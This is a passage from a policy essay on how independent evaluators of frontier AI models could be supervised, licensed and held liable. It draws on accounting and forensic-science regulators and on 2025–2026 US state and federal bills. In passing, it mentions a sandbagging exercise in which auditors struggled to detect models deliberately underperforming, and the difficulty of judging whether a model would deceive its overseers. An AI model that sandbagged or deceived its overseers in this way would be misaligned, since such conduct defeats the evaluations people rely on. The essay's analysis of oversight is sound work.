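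The PCAOB's position has also become less secure. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a provision to abolish it and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator that oversees it. The Senate removed the provision for procedural reasons. The SEC's new chairman then replaced the board's leadership. The powers of a similar supervisor for AI would likely also depend on who wins elections.

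### Two forensic regulators

The Texas Forensic Science Commission supervises people as well as laboratories. Since 2019, most forensic analysts working on Texas criminal cases have needed a licence from it, which requires specific coursework and an exam. The commission also accredits laboratories and investigates complaints of negligence or misconduct. In 2016 it reviewed the Austin police department's DNA laboratory and found that analysts had been using a scientifically unsupported method to interpret mixtures. The laboratory closed that June. It was accredited at the time, so outside assessors had visited without stopping the use of the method. The commission found the problem because it examined whether the science was right, while assessors can easily end up checking whether staff followed their own manual.

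Texas law makes the commission's written reports inadmissible in court. This may encourage laboratories to be frank with investigators, but it means a defendant has to prove the same fault with other evidence.

England and Wales have had a Forensic Science Regulator since 2007, but for years the regulator could only persuade. In 2017 Randox Testing Services told police that somebody might have manipulated drug test data at its Manchester laboratory, which put more than 10,000 cases in doubt. Neither the laboratory's accreditor nor the regulator had caught the problem. Parliament gave the regulator legal powers in 2021, and a statutory code of practice came into force in October 2023. The regulator can now investigate work that puts justice at risk and order a provider to stop until it has fixed the problem. Courts can take a breach of the code into account when deciding how far to trust the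 evidence.

The British regulator doesn't license individual analysts, so its approach is lighter than the Texan one. It might suit AI better at first, because it is easier to specify how to do a test than to define who is qualified to evaluate AI.

### What the states require

No American state yet has a supervisor like these for AI evaluators. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how much they used outside evaluators. Neither law requires an outside audit, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. Advocates wanted an audit requirement in both, but neither final law included one, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

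States went further in 2026.

| Law | Must a developer hire an outside auditor? | Who supervises the auditor? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | No | Nobody |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No | Nobody |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes, every year from 2028 | No dedicated body |
| AB 1405 (California) | No | A state agency, through a compulsory register from 2029 |
| SB 813 (California) | No | The same agency, for evaluators that apply; criteria due by 2028 |
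| HB 797 (Virginia) | No | Nobody yet; a state commission is studying licences |

The Illinois law applies to developers that build the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must send it to the state and publish a summary and a redacted version. This is already more than the White House accord requires. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

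The developer still chooses the auditor. According to Cooley, auditors follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which accountants have but frontier AI evaluators mostly lack. Cooley also warns its clients that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in a lawsuit, and advises them to consider legal privilege before the first audit. A developer that takes this advice will want the report to contain no more than the law requires.

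California has two laws that concern evaluators. From 2029, anyone who audits a developer's compliance with state AI law must be registered. The law, as published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), forbids auditors to review their own work or discuss employment with the client during the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from working for the client for a year afterwards, but the final one lets an auditor start the week after the report is done. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct the problem. The law also protects an auditor's staff if they report misconduct, and the KPMG case suggests that this protection is valuable.

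The register has no entrance exam and no routine inspections. An auditor lists its credentials, describes itself in up to 500 words and explains the basis for any claims about its accuracy. The state must announce that registration is not an endorsement. But it also requires auditors to show their registration number on all advertisements, and many customers will mistake the number for an endorsement.

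SB 813 sets a higher but voluntary standard. The state will designate "independent verification organisations" (IVOs) that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. The version in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets an IVO charge the developer a market rate, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. It also lists reasons for suspending an IVO, including conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

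Fathom, the group that interviewed evaluators about how buyers choose them, is a determined promoter of the idea. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. Virginia's law calls for advice on licensing IVOs, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill there in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

### The federal draft

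On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page discussion draft for comment (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026)). The draft would have blocked some state AI laws for three years, as the title of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) indicates.

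The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would allow only licensed IVOs to do the audits. The director of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would issue the licences. Every large frontier developer would have to retain an IVO within a year and again every six months. The IVO would get unredacted records and access to staff, and would have to describe any material limit on what it saw. The director could order a further audit to check whether the first one's findings can be reproduced.

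An applicant would have to demonstrate its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". IVOs would report their funding and examine the ties of their own staff and leaders, and the lead partner would sign a statement that the IVO had no conflicts. The draft leaves the limits on conflicts of interest to the director's regulations. It also lets the developer choose its IVO and doesn't say who pays. If developers do, an IVO could count as independent of the industry while earning nearly all its income from it, unless the regulations rule that out.

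The draft requires more than anyone can currently deliver. An IVO would have to judge whether a developer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, which the draft defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. That judgment is as much political as technical. Before granting a licence, the director would have to find that every part of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure this result for every category of catastrophic risk. In the British sandbagging game, skilled auditors classified one model in five correctly. Given that finding, a director who applied the draft literally might not grant any licences.

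The rule on expulsion is just as strict. The director would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, however careful the work had been. If an excellent IVO wrongly cleared a model in 3% of its audits, it would have a 31% chance of making at least one such mistake in 12 audits (1 − 0.97¹²). A director might avoid looking for mistakes if finding any meant closing one of the country's few competent evaluators. Graded penalties like the PCAOB's would work better.

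Three other features would weaken the supervision:

- Time. The government would have 60 days to establish CAISI in law and three more months to appoint its director, which leaves about seven months to write the rules and license IVOs before the first deadline. The whole section would expire after three years.
- Secrecy. Audit reports would go to the director and to any state attorneys general who asked for them, but the section doesn't require anyone to publish them, and it exempts them from freedom of information requests.
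- Mixed aims. The draft also tells CAISI to speed up the secure adoption of AI and keep the United States ahead in the field. An official with those duties may find it awkward to expel the IVO that cleared the country's leading model.

The draft as a whole went no further, but on 23 July Obernolte introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its sponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. In a press release, Fathom (2026) called it the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce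 it.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues would have a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB supervise evaluators. The government would approve its standards, which would give it legitimacy, but the body could hire and change its methods as quickly as a private company. Accreditation would come in several tiers, with endorsements for specialties, and the body could revoke it.

The endorsements are the best part of the plan, because a firm that knows how to check controls would not automatically be allowed to test for biological weapons. The weak point is the body's independence, since many of the people who could run it work for evaluators or developers. The PCAOB limits this problem by allowing only two of its five board members to be accountants. An AI supervisor could similarly limit the number of board members from developers and evaluators, and bar its inspectors from moving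 straight to a firm it inspects.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that companies, donors, investors and insurers could pay for independent research into the quality of audits and auditors, and publish the results. This would need no legislation. Epoch AI's work on benchmarks and the NIST team's work on DNA software have shown how much outsiders can learn this way.

### Who can sue an evaluator

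A lawsuit is another form of supervision, but people who rely on an evaluator's report often can't bring one. In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified the accounts of a rubber importer that was insolvent, and supplied 32 signed copies for the importer to show around. A lender, Ultramares, relied on one and lost its money. In 1931 New York's highest court refused to let Ultramares sue the accountants for carelessness, because a single slip could then expose accountants to claims of any size from people they had never heard of. The court did let the lender pursue a claim for fraud.

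Many states have since widened the rule a little. An adviser can owe a duty to a particular person or small group if it knew that they would rely on its report. If an evaluator's report on an X-ray program names a hospital as the intended reader, the hospital might have a claim, but someone who read the summary on the developer's website probably wouldn't.

Courts have been more willing to allow lawsuits against evaluators when people get hurt. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in a pair of shoes with the magazine's seal of approval. The magazine had invited shoppers to rely on its judgment. If a certified X-ray program missed a patient's tumour, she could try a similar argument, though she would have to show that the evaluator's carelessness contributed to her injury.

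This uncertainty frightens evaluators. Fathom reports that open-ended liability discourages firms from entering the field and that insurers have little basis for pricing policies. An evaluator with $5 million in revenue could not pay for a billion-dollar accident anyway, so unlimited liability would either keep it out of the field or stop deterring it once it had nothing left to lose.

The federal draft goes to the opposite extreme, barring people harmed in a catastrophe from suing a licensed IVO that had audited the model unless they could prove by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. An IVO that deliberately hid a fault would therefore be safe from lawsuits if the resulting disaster destroyed $2 billion of property but injured nobody. The draft sets daily fines for developers but none for IVOs, so such an IVO would mainly risk losing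 its licence.

Brundage and colleagues want narrower protection, which an evaluator would keep only while it followed established best practices and which would still leave victims someone to claim from. One way to do this would be to cap claims for honest mistakes at a multiple of the evaluator's fee, require insurance up to the cap, and set no cap for reckless or dishonest work. The evaluator could then calculate the most an ordinary error would cost it.

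### Legal protection for developers

The bigger argument is over whether developers should get legal protection for passing an audit. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a legal presumption in their favour in lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Supporters of this approach reasonably argue that developers need something in return for voluntary audits, which are expensive and can produce embarrassing evidence. They also argue that developers would know how much care is enough if there were a known standard.

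But the protection also makes a lenient evaluator more valuable to the developer. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages and a certificate would halve that, making the certificate worth $25 million a year. If a strict evaluator would grant it 60% of the time and a lenient one 95% of the time, the lenient one is worth an extra $8.75 million a year to the developer (0.35 × $25 million). That is nearly the price of the $10 million audit in the earlier example, and much more than New York's garages received for passing failing cars.

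The bargain could also leave people harmed by a model without compensation if a certificate protects the developer from liability for its mistakes and a licence does the same for the evaluator.

California dropped the presumption. Under the law it passed, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. This is a sensible compromise because a developer can show the jury a thorough audit, and the other side can ask who chose the auditor and what the audit didn't examine.

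### Whether licensing would come too early

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the auditor register because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors. Its witness, Laura Bennett, told legislators that a register without clear standards would encourage questionable audits and "breed distrust", Citizen Portal reports. The chamber represents companies that would have to undergo audits, but independent experts share its concern about standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

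A licence that prescribes methods can keep evaluators using bad ones. A regulator that listed approved tests in early 2025 would probably have relied heavily on benchmarks that newer models have since mastered, and evaluators would have had to keep running them. The federal draft partly addresses this by making obsolete methods a ground for revocation, but CAISI staff would have to notice that a method was obsolete. It is safer to license evaluators on whether they find planted faults and let them choose their methods.

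Licensing can also favour large accounting firms. Under AB 1405, a licensed accountant who follows the profession's own standards counts as meeting the law's independence rules, while every other auditor must follow the list in the law. The state also passes complaints about accountants to the Board of Accountancy, which is expert in audits but may know very little about language models. Accountants have a case for this treatment because their profession already has detailed rules and a regulator. The PCAOB's figures also suggest that the biggest firms do better work than the rest, but those figures cover audits of accounts rather than AI systems. A licence limited to particular kinds of work would let accountants check controls without shutting out the small firms that are better at testing models.

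Developers may capture the supervisor too. They have the most expertise, the most money for lobbying and the best jobs to offer its staff. SB 813 requires the working groups that will help set the criteria for IVOs to include engineers from competing AI companies. The groups need people who understand the models, but the state should publish what each member proposes, and evaluators' past results should count for more than anyone's opinion of them.

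These are good reasons to be careful about what a licence certifies, but waiting also has drawbacks. The six companies in the accord are hiring auditors this month, and Illinois will require audits a year before California's register opens. Without a supervisor, a buyer has only an evaluator's reputation to go on, and reputation did little to protect people living near Gujarat's factories. Patrick Sullivan, of the compliance firm A-LIGN, told Fathom that people will always suspect a paid auditor of partiality, and that somebody has to oversee the auditors and make them all follow the same rules.

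### Supervision in stages

A supervisor could start with the powers that do little harm if the methods turn out to be poor, and add the others when evidence supports them.

| Stage | What should trigger it | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| Register | The first audits under the accord | Lists evaluators, their ties, their past reports and who wrote them; takes complaints |
| Inspect | The first compulsory audits in Illinois, or serious harm from a system that an evaluator had cleared | Repeats part of each audit and publishes the results for each evaluator |
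| License | At least four evaluators pass blind tests in one kind of work | Licenses that kind of work only, for two years at a time |
| Give certificates legal weight | Several years of inspections in which clean reports mostly held up, and appointment by someone other than the developer | Certifies systems; courts may treat a certificate as stronger evidence |

A non-profit with a few million dollars could run the first stage without waiting for a law. It should also record evaluations that ended early, so that no company can withdraw from one unnoticed.

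Inspection would be cheaper for frontier AI than for accounting in one respect, because there would be fewer audits to inspect. The PCAOB has to sample from thousands of listed companies. If the six companies in the accord each had two audits a year, there would be only 12, so an AI supervisor could inspect part of every one. It should choose which part without telling the evaluator in advance. The supervisor would need the developer to preserve the tested version of the model, so this stage probably requires a law or a very firm contract.

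The licensing trigger is deliberately hard to meet, since a convincing blind test takes about 30 faulty models and as many sound ones. Some specialties might meet it in a couple of years. Others, such as judging whether a model would deceive its overseers in an untested situation, may not meet it for a long time, and the supervisor should say so publicly instead of issuing a weaker licence under the same name. Requiring four successful evaluators prevents the first to succeed from becoming a monopoly and leaves enough evaluators for random assignment.

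A stage should also be reversible. If inspectors find that licensed evaluators miss as many faults as unlicensed ones, the licence only keeps competitors out, and the supervisor should let it lapse while developing a better test.
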